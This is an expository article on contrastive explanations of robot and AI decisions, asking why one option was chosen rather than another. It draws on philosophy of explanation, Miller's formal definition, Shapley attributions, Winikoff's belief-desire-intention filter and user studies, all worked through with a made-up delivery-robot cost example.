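# Contrastive explanations of robot decisions: why the robot selected one option rather than another

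## What it means to explain a robot's choice by contrast

A contrastive explanation of a robot's decision answers the question "why did the robot select X rather than Y?" by giving only the differences between X and Y. The idea comes from philosophy, where several writers in the 1980s argued that why-questions usually contain a "rather than", whether stated or implied. In computing, the early medical expert system MYCIN let users ask "Why didn't you do X?", as Tim Miller notes in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). Roboticists now generate such answers for robots that plan ahead, robots that learned their behaviour, and robots that run through a tree of checks at regular intervals.

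Here is a made-up example. A delivery robot has to take a parcel from the post room to the far end of an office floor. It selects the route with the lowest cost, where

cost = minutes + 10 × expected collisions + private areas crossed.

Private areas are places like offices and the break room, where people would rather not have a camera rolling past. There are two routes.

| | Corridor A | Corridor B |
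|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 10 | 5 |
| Expected collisions | 0.1 (adds 1) | 0.5 (adds 5) |
| Private areas crossed | 2 | 5 |
| Cost | 13 | 15 |

The robot selects A, and somebody asks why.

Miller's survey of the social science, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), takes two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The *fact* is what happened, in this case the trip through corridor A. The *foil* is the alternative the person compares it with, such as a trip through corridor B. B would have been 5 minutes quicker, but it would have added 4 points for collisions and 3 for private areas, making it 2 points worse overall. A decent short answer would be, "B is faster, but the robot expected more collisions there and would have crossed three more private areas."

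Suppose instead that the person meant to ask why the robot didn't wait for the crowd in B to clear. Say the wait is eight minutes and reduces the expected collisions in B to 0.1. Waiting and then going through B takes 13 minutes, which, with 1 point for collisions and 5 for private areas, gives a total of 19. Collisions no longer help explain the choice, because they are now the same for both options. Time, which was B's only advantage before, now favours A.

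The person may instead be asking why the robot took the job at all. A robot that refuses and stays in the post room spends no minutes on the trip, hits nobody and crosses no private areas, so its cost is 0 and refusing easily ranks first under the formula. The numbers in the table therefore can't be used to explain why the robot selected A rather than refusing. It selected A because somebody gave it a parcel to deliver, and the formula only ranks the ways of delivering it.

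### The philosophers' version

The standard anecdote is about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A journalist supposedly asked him why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." In 1981 the philosopher Alan Garfinkel pointed out that this explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than other places. It doesn't explain why he robbed rather than not robbing, which is another reading of the same question.

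A farmer may explain a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to build up food reserves. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why there was one in India rather than in other countries.

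Christopher Hitchcock gives the clearest example in a chapter also called *Contrastive Explanation* (2012). The claim that Adam ate the apple because he was hungry is true if the foil is giving the apple back to Eve, but not if the foil is eating the pear, at least if Adam was so hungry that he would have eaten the first edible thing Eve handed him. Similarly, the delivery robot's order to deliver a parcel explains why it took A rather than refusing, but not why it took A rather than B.

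Not every philosopher agrees that "rather than" changes what a question asks. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?". This looks reasonable for the corridors, since the robot can't take both, and explaining why it took A therefore also explains why it didn't take B. Lipton objects that, on this view, anything that explains P against one incompatible foil should explain it against every other, and it doesn't. High altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race, if Johnson runs well at altitude and Christie doesn't, but it won't explain why Johnson rather than Williams won if Williams is an altitude specialist too.

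David Lewis had a better proposal, that an explanation of why P rather than Q should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. His wish to see friends doesn't explain the choice, since he had friends in both places. But if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, yet it clearly would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. The same problem can arise with a robot. Suppose corridors A and B both have open doors, and the robot goes through A. A's open door is a cause of the robot's going through A and would not have caused a trip through B, but nobody would accept it as the reason the robot chose A over B.

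Lipton's solution is the **Difference Condition**. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". An invitation from Monash explains a trip there rather than to Oxford if and only if Oxford sent no invitation. Similarly, an open door does not explain the robot's choice if both doors were open. The low collision figure for A meets the condition because B did not have a similarly low figure.

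Lipton acknowledges that the condition works best when there are two actual cases to compare, such as one patient with a disease and one without. He also acknowledges that it doesn't define what makes an event "corresponding" or settle what to do when several differences favour different options, as with the two corridors, where time favours B while collisions and privacy favour A. These problems are easier to handle for a robot with an explicit cost formula than for Lewis and his travel plans. The formula has an entry for each corridor under each heading, so it is clear which entries correspond, and it has weights, so the differences can be added up.

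Naming a specific foil, B, narrows down which way of not taking A is at issue. Without a foil, one could ask what would have been different if the robot had not gone through A, but Lipton considers this question hopelessly vague. A might have been locked, for example, or the battery flat, or the parcel lost. Naming B also holds fixed everything that A and B have in common, including things the person asking doesn't know about.

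### Miller's formal version

Miller turned the Difference Condition into a definition that can be checked against a model. The model is a structural causal model: a set of variables, some with values that come from outside and the rest with a function that computes each value from the others. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used such models to define an ordinary cause, roughly as a smallest set of values such that changing them would have stopped the event. Miller's main change, as *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) describes it, is to put pairs where there used to be single items. The thing to be explained is a pair of fact and foil. The thing that explains it is a pair too:

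⟨V = v, V = v′⟩

V stands for one or more variables, v for the values they actually had, and v′ for other values. The pair has to meet five conditions:

- V = v is part of a cause of the fact.
- The foil did not happen.
- V = v′ would be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows.
- The two halves have no value in common. This is the Difference Condition.
- V is as large as it can be, so that no difference of this kind gets left out.

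Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. In its simple table, a bee has six legs, five eyes, a stinger and four wings, and a fly has six legs, five eyes, no stinger and two wings. If someone asks why the program output "bee" rather than "fly", the answer is that the picture shows a stinger, which flies lack, and four wings rather than two. The six legs were also a cause of the output "bee", but they are not part of the answer because flies have six legs too.

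In Miller's account, an explanation is often smaller than the cause because it also leaves out what the person already knows. For example, a planner might choose between one action that achieves goals 1 and 3 and another that achieves goals 2 and 3. Its current goals are 1 and 3, so it selects the first action. Goal 3 is not part of the cause, since either action would achieve it. To select the second action, the planner would need to have goal 2 instead of goal 1. If the person already knows that goal 1 is a goal, the whole explanation is that goal 2 isn't.

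Some foils are impossible. If the person asks why the robot didn't use corridor C, and builders bricked up corridor C last year, the robot doesn't go that way in any situation in the model, so there is no difference to cite. In Miller's view, the answer should then simply be that the foil can't happen. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), which deals with programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals, excludes such foils by defining a valid foil as something that the agent did not do but could have done in place of the fact.

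So far every question has had the form "why P rather than Q?", where Q never happened. Miller calls these counterfactual questions and distinguishes them from *bi-factual* questions, which ask "why P here but Q there?" about two things that both happened, in different situations. Suppose that the delivery robot went through A today and through B yesterday. Yesterday B was nearly empty, with 0.1 expected collisions, so it cost 11 against A's 13. The answer is the change in B's expected collisions, and it requires no imagined case because both trips are on record. The change can also be in the robot. If last week's software multiplied collisions by 2 instead of 10, then B cost 11 last week and A cost 12.2, with the same people in the corridors. In that case, the software change explains why the robot has stopped using B.

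Bi-factual questions seem natural to ask about a machine that does the same job every day. Miller found hardly any work in AI that tried to answer them, and the methods for robots mostly answer "rather than" questions.

### Finishing the sentence

Most people would explain the delivery robot's choice with a sentence like "It selected A because if it had selected B...", which is harder to finish properly than it seems.

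A contrastive explanation needs a predicted outcome for the rejected option and a criterion by which that outcome is worse. The robot didn't go through B, so the 0.5 collisions are a forecast, and the explanation can be no better than that forecast. "If it had selected B, it would have arrived five minutes earlier" is a true prediction, but it doesn't explain the choice, since arriving earlier is good. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) lists some of the ways one plan can be better than others, such as being the shortest, the safest or the closest to what people prefer. The choice of criterion matters because B is better on time but worse on safety and people's preferences.

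*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) explains an agent's action by identifying an undesirable event that would have occurred if the agent had acted differently. Its program draws up work schedules for nurses and assigns penalty points to undesirable outcomes. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so a night shift that needs three nurses and gets one adds 7 points. Splitting a nurse's two weekly days off adds 3. When a user asks about an assignment, the program compares the actual schedule with one in which that assignment is different, and looks for penalties.

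The last part of a contrastive explanation, and the easiest to forget, is the claim that the comparison produced the choice. Merhout and Inclezan introduce their method with a vehicle that took road A. The trip would have been longer had it not taken road A, so they conclude that it took road A to save time. But the vehicle might have taken road A because it was programmed to avoid left turns, in which case the time saved would be a coincidence. This inference is much safer for the nurse schedules, because the scheduling program itself works by avoiding the same penalties cited in the explanation. For other robots, the inference needs checking.

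An answer of this kind is an **answer by consequence**, which has the form "if the robot had selected Y, Z would have happened." The same question can also have an **answer by condition**, which has the form "if C had been different, the robot would have selected Y." An example is "If corridor B had had fewer than 0.3 expected collisions, the robot would have selected B." The threshold is 0.3 because B's total is 5 for minutes, plus 5 for private areas, plus ten times the expected collisions, which is less than 13 only when the expected collisions are below 0.3.

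*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a robot that runs memory exercises. The robot shows the user a sequence of symbols, the user gets it wrong, and the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why it ended the task rather than repeating the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence. This is useful because it shows exactly what the decision depended on, but it doesn't explain what would have been wrong with repeating the sequence for a frustrated person. The caregiver can probably guess, but an answer based on consequences would have to state the reason, which would require predicting how the person would react.

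Miller's pairs are closer to the answer by condition, since the second half of each pair is what the foil would have required. Neither form is always the right one. The consequences will probably be more useful to a person who wants to know whether the robot's choice was sensible, and the condition to a person who wants it to use corridor B tomorrow.

Both forms contain an "if", but Winikoff distinguishes them from hypothetical questions. A contrastive question is about why the agent did one thing rather than another. A hypothetical question, such as "What would the robot do if corridor B were empty?", is about something the robot did not do, so there is no decision to explain. Answering the contrastive question may well involve working out the hypothetical one. But somebody who asks only the hypothetical question might be planning next week's deliveries, with no interest in why the robot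 went through A this morning.

Papers in this field use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" inconsistently. Miller's survey notes that "counterfactual" can mean either a cause that was absent or an outcome that did not occur. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reserves "contrastive" for the difference between two outcomes and "counterfactual" for the smallest change of input that would alter the outcome, and notes that people often confuse the two. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the past events that would have brought about the foil.

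These differences matter once there are more than two options. If the robot can choose only A or B, anything that makes it reject A sends it to B. But suppose there is also a third corridor with a cost of 14. If A takes five minutes longer, its cost rises to 18 and the robot switches to the third corridor, not to B. Saying "A was not slow enough" then correctly identifies what would have changed the decision, but it doesn't explain why the robot chose A rather than B.

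### Plans, policies and behaviour trees

How anyone computes such an answer depends on how the robot makes its decisions.

A **plan** is a sequence of actions that takes the robot from its current state to its goal, such as "leave the post room, go through A, hand over the parcel". In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) treat the cost of a plan as the sum of the costs of its actions. The foil can be a different action at one step or an entirely different plan.

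A **Markov decision process**, or MDP, models decisions in a world where the same action can have different results. It consists of states, the actions the robot can take, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward or cost for each action in each state. The definition in *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) also includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

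A **policy** is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state. Where a plan lists what to do next and after that, a policy also covers the states that the robot never expected to reach, and in many learned systems it gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice. (Merhout and Inclezan use the word in its everyday sense, for a rule of conduct such as "do not understaff a shift".)

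A **behaviour tree** is a tree of checks and actions that controls a robot. At regular intervals, a signal passes from the root down the branches, and each part it reaches reports success, failure or "still running". Love and colleagues describe the two basic ways of joining the parts. A sequence succeeds only if all its children succeed, while a fallback tries its children from left to right until one succeeds or is still running.

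Robots that decide in different ways could make the same trip through corridor A. A planner may have calculated a cost of 13 for A and 15 for B and compared them. A behaviour tree may only have checked corridor B for people, found some, and fallen back on A. For the robot with the behaviour tree, "if B had been empty, the robot would have selected B" describes how it made the choice. "B would have cost 15" is also true, but that cost played no part in the decision.

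## How a contrastive answer differs from a feature attribution and from a full trace

The delivery robot's trip through corridor A has at least three true explanations, and they look very different.

| Kind of explanation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | What made up A's cost? | Time 10, private areas 2, collisions 1 |
| Full trace | How did the robot end up in A? | Somebody gave it a parcel for the far end of the floor. It knew of two open routes. It estimated the minutes, collisions and private areas for each, got totals of 13 and 15, and took the lower one |
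| Contrastive explanation | Why A rather than B? | B is 5 minutes faster, but A saves 4 points on collisions and 3 on private areas |

A **feature attribution** gives each input a score for its contribution to one output, here the cost of A. A **full-trace explanation** lists every goal, belief, rule or step that led to the decision. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) classes both as "attributive" explanations because both give the reasons for a single outcome. It reserves "contrastive" for answers to questions like "why not something else?" and "what if?"

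The trace in the table contains the answer to "why not B?", since it includes both totals, but the person has to search the trace for it. The attribution doesn't contain the answer.

### How Shapley scores work

Many feature attributions use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In an attribution, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. The calculation starts with every input at a baseline value, such as zero. It then switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each switch. Because the change can depend on which inputs came earlier, the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average:

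score of input i = average over all orders of [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S is the set of inputs that come before i in the order, and f(S) is the output when those inputs have their actual values and the rest are still at the baseline.

Suppose the robot's formula added 6 points for any corridor that is both dark and crowded. If these two features are introduced one at a time, whichever comes second adds all 6 points. Each comes second in half of the possible orders, so each scores 3.

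Three inputs can be ordered in only six ways, but the number of orders grows very quickly as inputs are added. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, calculating the average exactly is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so programs usually estimate it from a sample.

The robot's real formula has no combinations like "dark and crowded". It just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For formulas of this kind, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that the order makes no difference, and each score is simply the input's weight times its distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, corridor A gets these scores:

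- Time: 1 × 10 = 10
- Collisions: 10 × 0.1 = 1
- Private areas: 1 × 2 = 2

The scores add up to 13, A's cost, and time has by far the highest score. Someone who asks why the robot took A and hears that time was the biggest factor will probably conclude that A was faster, when it actually takes twice as long as B.

The arithmetic is correct. A baseline of zero means the robot stays in the post room and doesn't do the job, so the scores explain why going through A gets a penalty of 13 points rather than none. Time accounts for most of that penalty. A's scores would still be 10, 1 and 2 if corridor B flooded, because they don't depend on B.

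Miller gives a similar example of a program that labels pictures of animals. For a picture of a crow, a good attribution highlights the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour, because these match the program's model of a crow. But a person who asks why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie" already knows the animal is a bird, and magpies have beaks and feathers too. A better answer mentions only how a magpie differs, such as its white colouring and (in Miller's example, at least) its larger wingspan. Miller adds that people are more likely to ask about a magpie than about an emu. Since they usually ask about an alternative similar to the actual outcome, the difference is usually small.

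### Attributing the difference

People who like attributions have a good reply to all this, which is to pick a better baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the baseline, or "reference", to fit the comparison they have in mind. If x is the actual input and r is the reference, the scores add up to f(x) − f(r). With corridor B as the reference, the scores for A look like this:

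| | Points for A | Points for B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Collisions | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Private areas | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Total | 13 | 15 | −2 |

A plus sign means that the input counts against A relative to B. Time now correctly counts against A, but the other two inputs together favor A by a larger amount. These numbers are the same as those in the contrastive explanation.

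Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. In a comparison with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. In a comparison with only the accepted applications, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11, but someone who saw only the first comparison would have missed three of the differences between this applicant and the successful ones.

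Kumar and colleagues interpret ordinary Shapley scores as already answering a contrastive question, why the output was f(x) rather than the average output. But the average may not correspond to anything that could happen. The average of corridors A and B takes 7.5 minutes and crosses 3.5 private areas, though a real corridor can only cross a whole number of them. Compared with this average, A scores +2.5 for time, −2 for collisions and −1.5 for private areas. The signs are right, but only because there are just two corridors. With twenty, the average could be very different from the corridor the person had in mind.

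Using B as the reference only works if each option comes with its own inputs. A learned policy usually looks at one situation and gives a score to each action, so the inputs for "take A" and "take B" are the same camera image. The crow and the magpie have the same problem, since there is only one picture. In these cases one can attribute the score of each option separately and subtract:

contrastive score of input i = (score of i for X) − (score of i for Y)

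*Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) studies this subtraction for systems that decide by weighing arguments for and against each option. In its toy example, the system decides that an animal that has stripes and eats plants is a zebra. The stripes explain why it chose "zebra" rather than "horse", since horses eat plants too, while the diet explains why it chose "zebra" rather than "tiger".

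They also prove that, under mild assumptions, subtraction is the only way to combine two ordinary attributions that has the following properties:

- Swapping X and Y flips the sign of every score.
- An input with no influence on Y keeps the score it had for X.
- The scores for X against Y equal the scores for X against some third option plus the scores for that option against Y.

This is a good argument for subtracting, but the resulting numbers still can't safely be read as "what if" statements. Yin and colleagues show that removing an argument with a positive score always narrows the gap between X and Y if the original scores come from removing each argument and measuring the change, but may not if they are Shapley scores.

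Subtraction also can't show what each option would lead to unless the inputs already describe it. In the corridor example, the inputs are forecasts of what each trip would involve, so the attribution reads like an explanation of consequences. If the inputs are pixels, the attribution may show that a patch in the upper left of the image favoured A, but the person has to guess what the robot expected to happen in B. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that attributions for learned policies in general may reveal which features influenced an action, but don't show how the action serves the robot's long-term objective or how the robot expects to deal with what follows.

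One way around this is to split up the expected rewards instead of the inputs. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues train an agent to forecast each type of reward separately, so that they can subtract one action's forecasts from another's, type by type. They then look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For the two corridors, A is 5 points worse on time, 4 points better on collisions and 3 points better on private areas. Neither advantage alone outweighs the disadvantage, so the explanation has to include both.

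This shows that private areas changed the robot's choice, which the first attribution hid. They had a score of only 2 out of 13, but without them in the formula, A would have a cost of 11 and B a cost of 10, so the robot would have gone through B.

Attributions are also a poor guide to what would change the decision. One can work it out when the score is a simple sum like the robot's, as with the threshold of 0.3 expected collisions for corridor B, but not when the function is curved. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, and their only input gets an attribution of +2. Any change to x would lower their score, because 2 is the maximum. But since the attribution is positive and their x is above average, they might think that raising x would help.

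### A full trace from beliefs and goals

Early expert systems explained their conclusions by displaying the rules that had led to them. According to Čyras and colleagues, a major problem with these traces was that they left out the system's general goals and its problem-solving strategy. A reader could therefore follow every step without knowing its purpose.

The full explanations in Winikoff's work on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents do include the goals. Besides its explicit beliefs and goals, such an agent has a library of plans, which Winikoff represents as a **goal-plan tree**. Each node is either an action or a goal. An action has conditions that must hold before it and conditions that hold after it. A goal has branches below it, and its type determines whether the agent must complete all of them in a fixed order, complete all of them in any order, or choose only one. A branch can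 have a condition that must be true before the agent can take it.

The example is an agent that wants coffee:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one): take own card, or take a colleague's card
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order): go to the office, get a pod, get the coffee
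  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money (do in order): go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

Kitchen coffee is free but bad, and shop coffee is good but expensive. Suppose the agent has money and could use either card, but Ann is out. It takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Somebody then asks why it took its own card.

Winikoff's method answers by collecting three kinds of explanatory factor. One kind is *desires*, which are the goals above the action in the tree. The method skips "choose one" goals, because "I want kitchen coffee" already implies "I want coffee" and is more informative.

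The *beliefs* are the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out alternatives. The first kind includes the agent having its own card, or a card being available. It also includes the conditions for earlier actions, except those the agent brought about itself. If the agent had walked to the shop, for instance, the explanation wouldn't mention that it was at the shop. Ann not being in her office is a belief of the second kind.

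The *valuings* are preferences. If another branch was available, the method adds that the agent prefers the one it took. This explains rather little, because the method infers the preference from the choice it is meant to explain. Winikoff notes that adding information to the tree about what each option is good or bad for would allow an answer like "shop coffee is too expensive".

For the question about the card, the method finds six factors: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. All six are true, but most don't help someone who only wondered why the agent didn't borrow a card.

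### Using the question as a filter

Winikoff treats "why X rather than Y?" as a filter on the full explanation. The method still explains why the agent did X, but it removes whatever doesn't help to explain why the agent didn't do Y:

1. It removes desires and conditions that belong to goals above both X and the foil, because the agent would have had these either way.
2. It removes the conditions for actions that came before X. Winikoff's reasoning is that a person who asks about X had no problem with the earlier actions, or they would have asked about those.
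3. It removes excluded alternatives and preferences from decisions higher up in the tree, but keeps those from the lowest decision point that X and the foil have in common.

The exception in the last step is necessary because the agent chose between its own card and the colleague's card at "Get a staff card", the goal above both. If the method removed everything connected to shared goals, it would also remove the preference for the agent's own card, which is the main thing the person wants to know.

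The table shows the effect for two foils. Winikoff works through the example with the colleague's card, and the other follows from the same rules.

| Factor | Kind | Why its own card rather than a colleague's? | Why its own card rather than going to the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | Removed | Kept |
| Had its own card | Belief | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Belief | Removed | Kept |
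| Ann was not in her office | Belief | Removed | Kept |
| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Kept | Kept |
| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | Removed | Kept |

For the colleague's card, the filter cuts the six factors to two: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that card. The filter removes nothing for the shop, because the kitchen and the shop are separate branches from the top of the tree and share no goal above that point.

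Some of what remains in the shop column is clearly irrelevant, such as Ann's absence, which rules out office coffee but has no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop. The filter keeps this fact because it keeps everything about the decision point, including alternatives nobody asked about. Lipton's Difference Condition is stricter and would exclude Ann's absence, since she is out of her office whether the agent goes to the kitchen or to the shop.

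To find out how much the filter shortens explanations in general, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, a maximum depth of 5, and between two and five branches under each goal. These settings came from an existing tree with 22 nodes. For every action in every tree, the program generated a run in which the agent performed that action, then compared the size of the full explanation with that of the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

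Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, adding more barely changed the median size of the contrastive explanation. Contrastive explanations were also much smaller than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics application.

The contrastive explanations were bound to be shorter, because the filter can only remove factors. The flat median is more interesting because it suggests that much of what a larger tree adds to the full explanation lies above the point where the fact and the foil diverge, where the filter removes it. The test also gives every foil equal weight, including remote ones like the trip to the shop. If Miller is right that people mostly ask about close alternatives, the reduction for real questions may be larger than in this test. But we can't tell from the number of factors whether the method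 removed the right ones.

### Which explanation to use when

For debugging, the full trace is usually the safest choice, because a fault may affect both options equally. Suppose somebody typed the wrong address and the parcel should have gone to the office next door. Corridors A and B both lead to the far end of the floor, so an explanation of why the robot took A rather than B need not mention the address, which the full trace includes.

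If the programmer already has a specific suspicion, though, they can find the fault faster with a contrast. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. With one learning method, the agent stopped in the square directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into the wall on its right until time ran out. They compared the agent's forecasts for "right" and "up" separately for each type of reward. The forecasts for treasure were similar, but the agent also expected some gold if it went right. The learning method trained the forecast for gold separately from the one for treasure, as if the agent would collect the gold afterwards, which it never did. Going up would have ended the game, so it looked like giving up the gold. A single total for each action would not have shown that the gold forecast was the cause.

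An audit covers many decisions at once. Marfil and colleagues call questions about how a robot decides in general "global" and questions about one decision at one time "local". An office manager might want to know whether privacy has much effect on the robot's decisions, and naming a foil for each of a thousand trips would be tedious. Attributions are convenient here because the manager can average them over all the trips. But as the corridor example shows, an input with a small score can still decide the outcome, so the manager should also count how many trips would have gone differently if the formula had left out private areas.

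An auditor also has to know which kind of score they are looking at. Merrick and Taly describe a hypothetical hiring model that recommends every man and no women, regardless of lifting ability. In their made-up data, everyone who is good at lifting is a man. For a man who is good at lifting, the standard definition of SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, gives his sex and his lifting ability 0.05 each. A variant called KernelSHAP gives 0.10 to his sex and nothing to his lifting ability. The standard scores would make the model seem much less biased than it is.

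One weakness of KernelSHAP is that it tests the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe research in which a discriminatory model behaved differently on those combinations and so appeared fair. Explanations can also differ by chance. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP (2026)* traces these differences to the random sampling in the calculation and to the training of the model.

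For a person puzzled by a single decision, a contrastive explanation works best, provided that its foil is the alternative they have in mind. The explanation leaves out what the fact and the foil have in common, on the assumption that the person already accepts it. If the person had a different foil in mind, the explanation may leave out what they wanted to know.

A contrastive explanation can omit the fact a person needs, as two scenarios in Winikoff's experiment with people show. In one, a robot cooking a pancake flips it with a spatula. The full explanation includes the fact that the first side was ready. The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, which also requires the first side to be ready, so the contrastive explanation is just "I did this because I have a spatula". That doesn't help a person who wondered why the robot didn't leave the pancake in the pan for another minute.

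In the other case, a search-and-rescue drone has agreed to guide a first responder but flies towards a charging station instead. The foil was charging the battery. A low battery is a reason both to fly to the station and to charge there, so the filter removed it, and the drone explained only that it "was not at the charging station". Participants preferred the full explanation in both cases, as the responder presumably would have, since it gave the reason the drone was leaving.

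## Finding out which alternative the person has in mind

To explain why it selected X rather than Y, a robot must first identify Y, which people often leave unstated. Someone who asks "Why did you go through corridor A?" might want to know why the robot didn't use corridor B, why it didn't wait for the crowd in B to clear, or why it took the job at all, and each of these questions needs a different answer.

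### What people ask

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed animations of three plans to 15 people with no background in planning. In the first, a family of five crosses a river in a boat. In the second, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages, and in the third, a robot places objects on a grid. Participants watched each video until they ran out of questions, and wrote down 168 questions in total.

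Of these, 151 (89.9%) were contrastive why-questions about specific decisions in the plan. The researchers sorted them into seven forms:

| Form of the question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan include action A, rather than not include it? | 75 |
| Why does the plan have action A at this point, rather than action B? | 35 |
| Why does the plan leave out action A, rather than include it? | 17 |
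| Why does A come before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
| Why does A happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than some time earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why does A not happen within a certain period, rather than happen within it? | 2 |

Of the other 17 questions, 11 began with "what" or "how". The remaining six were why-questions unrelated to planning, such as why a pink square in the animation had turned green.

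The 89.9% is less impressive than it looks. When a question about an action had no stated alternative, the researchers filled in "rather than not doing it", which can be added to any question about why a robot did something. For the second and third videos, they also told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. Still, 65 of the 67 questions about the first video were why-questions, even though participants could ask whatever they liked.

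Only 35 questions named another action that the plan could have had at the same point. In one of them, a participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should pick up the daughter. That second part gives the robot its foil. The 75 questions in the top row of the table are harder to answer because they give the robot only the fact. "Rather than not going through A" covers B, waiting, refusing the job and everything else the robot could have done, which is the vagueness that Lipton complained about. A planner can ban the action and plan again, but the alternative it picks may not be the one the person had in mind.

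Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, 2025) collected a much larger set of questions, this time for household robots. They showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing chores, and asked which questions the robot should be able to answer. Only 9.8% of the 1,893 questions were why-questions. More than twice as many were about details of the job, such as the cooking temperature.

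The difference between the two studies is probably due in large part to what the participants knew. Krarup and colleagues first described their planning problems in detail, so participants had less need to ask what had happened. But when people did ask why, they named an alternative at roughly similar rates in both studies. In the household set, 28% of the why-questions stated a contrast, and in the planning study, 35 of the 151 (23%) named another action.

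A foil can be hard to use even when the person states it. One of the household questions was why the robot had thrown away the milk immediately instead of asking first. If asking is not among the robot's possible actions, the robot has nothing to compare its choice with. Another question was why the robot had bumped into the bed, which it presumably didn't choose to do.

### Asking the person

The simplest solution is for the robot to ask, "Rather than what?", since the person knows best which alternative they had in mind. Winikoff similarly recommends having people name that alternative, the foil, in their question.

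The person may not have an alternative in mind. Krarup and colleagues allow for people who have no alternative plan and are just curious about what else was possible. If the robot asks these people to name a foil, they will have to make one up.

Asking also takes effort. Zana Buçinca and colleagues write in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that a system that gives advice can learn the foil by making people enter their own choice first, but that people generally dislike getting AI support after they have already decided. This objection seems weaker for a robot in a corridor, because somebody who has just asked it a question has already started the conversation and shouldn't much mind a short follow-up. The robot could offer options, such as "Do you mean rather than corridor B, or rather than waiting?", but it would still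 have to guess which options to include.

### Taking the robot's second choice

Many methods for explaining classifiers use the alternative that the model rates closest to the actual outcome. For a robot that compares costs, the equivalent is the option with the second-lowest cost. This option is easy to find, requires no information about the person, and fits Miller's point that people tend to ask about alternatives similar to what happened.

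The trouble is that it is the robot's ranking. Suppose the delivery robot has a third corridor available:

| | Corridor A | Corridor B | Third corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Expected collisions | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Private areas crossed | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost | 13 | 15 | 14 |

The robot's second choice is the third corridor, so the robot would explain that A is two minutes faster, although A crosses one more private area. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who wonders why the robot ignored the five-minute route. Buçinca and colleagues make the same objection to foils that come from the model. People who ask why are often puzzled because they would have ranked the options differently.

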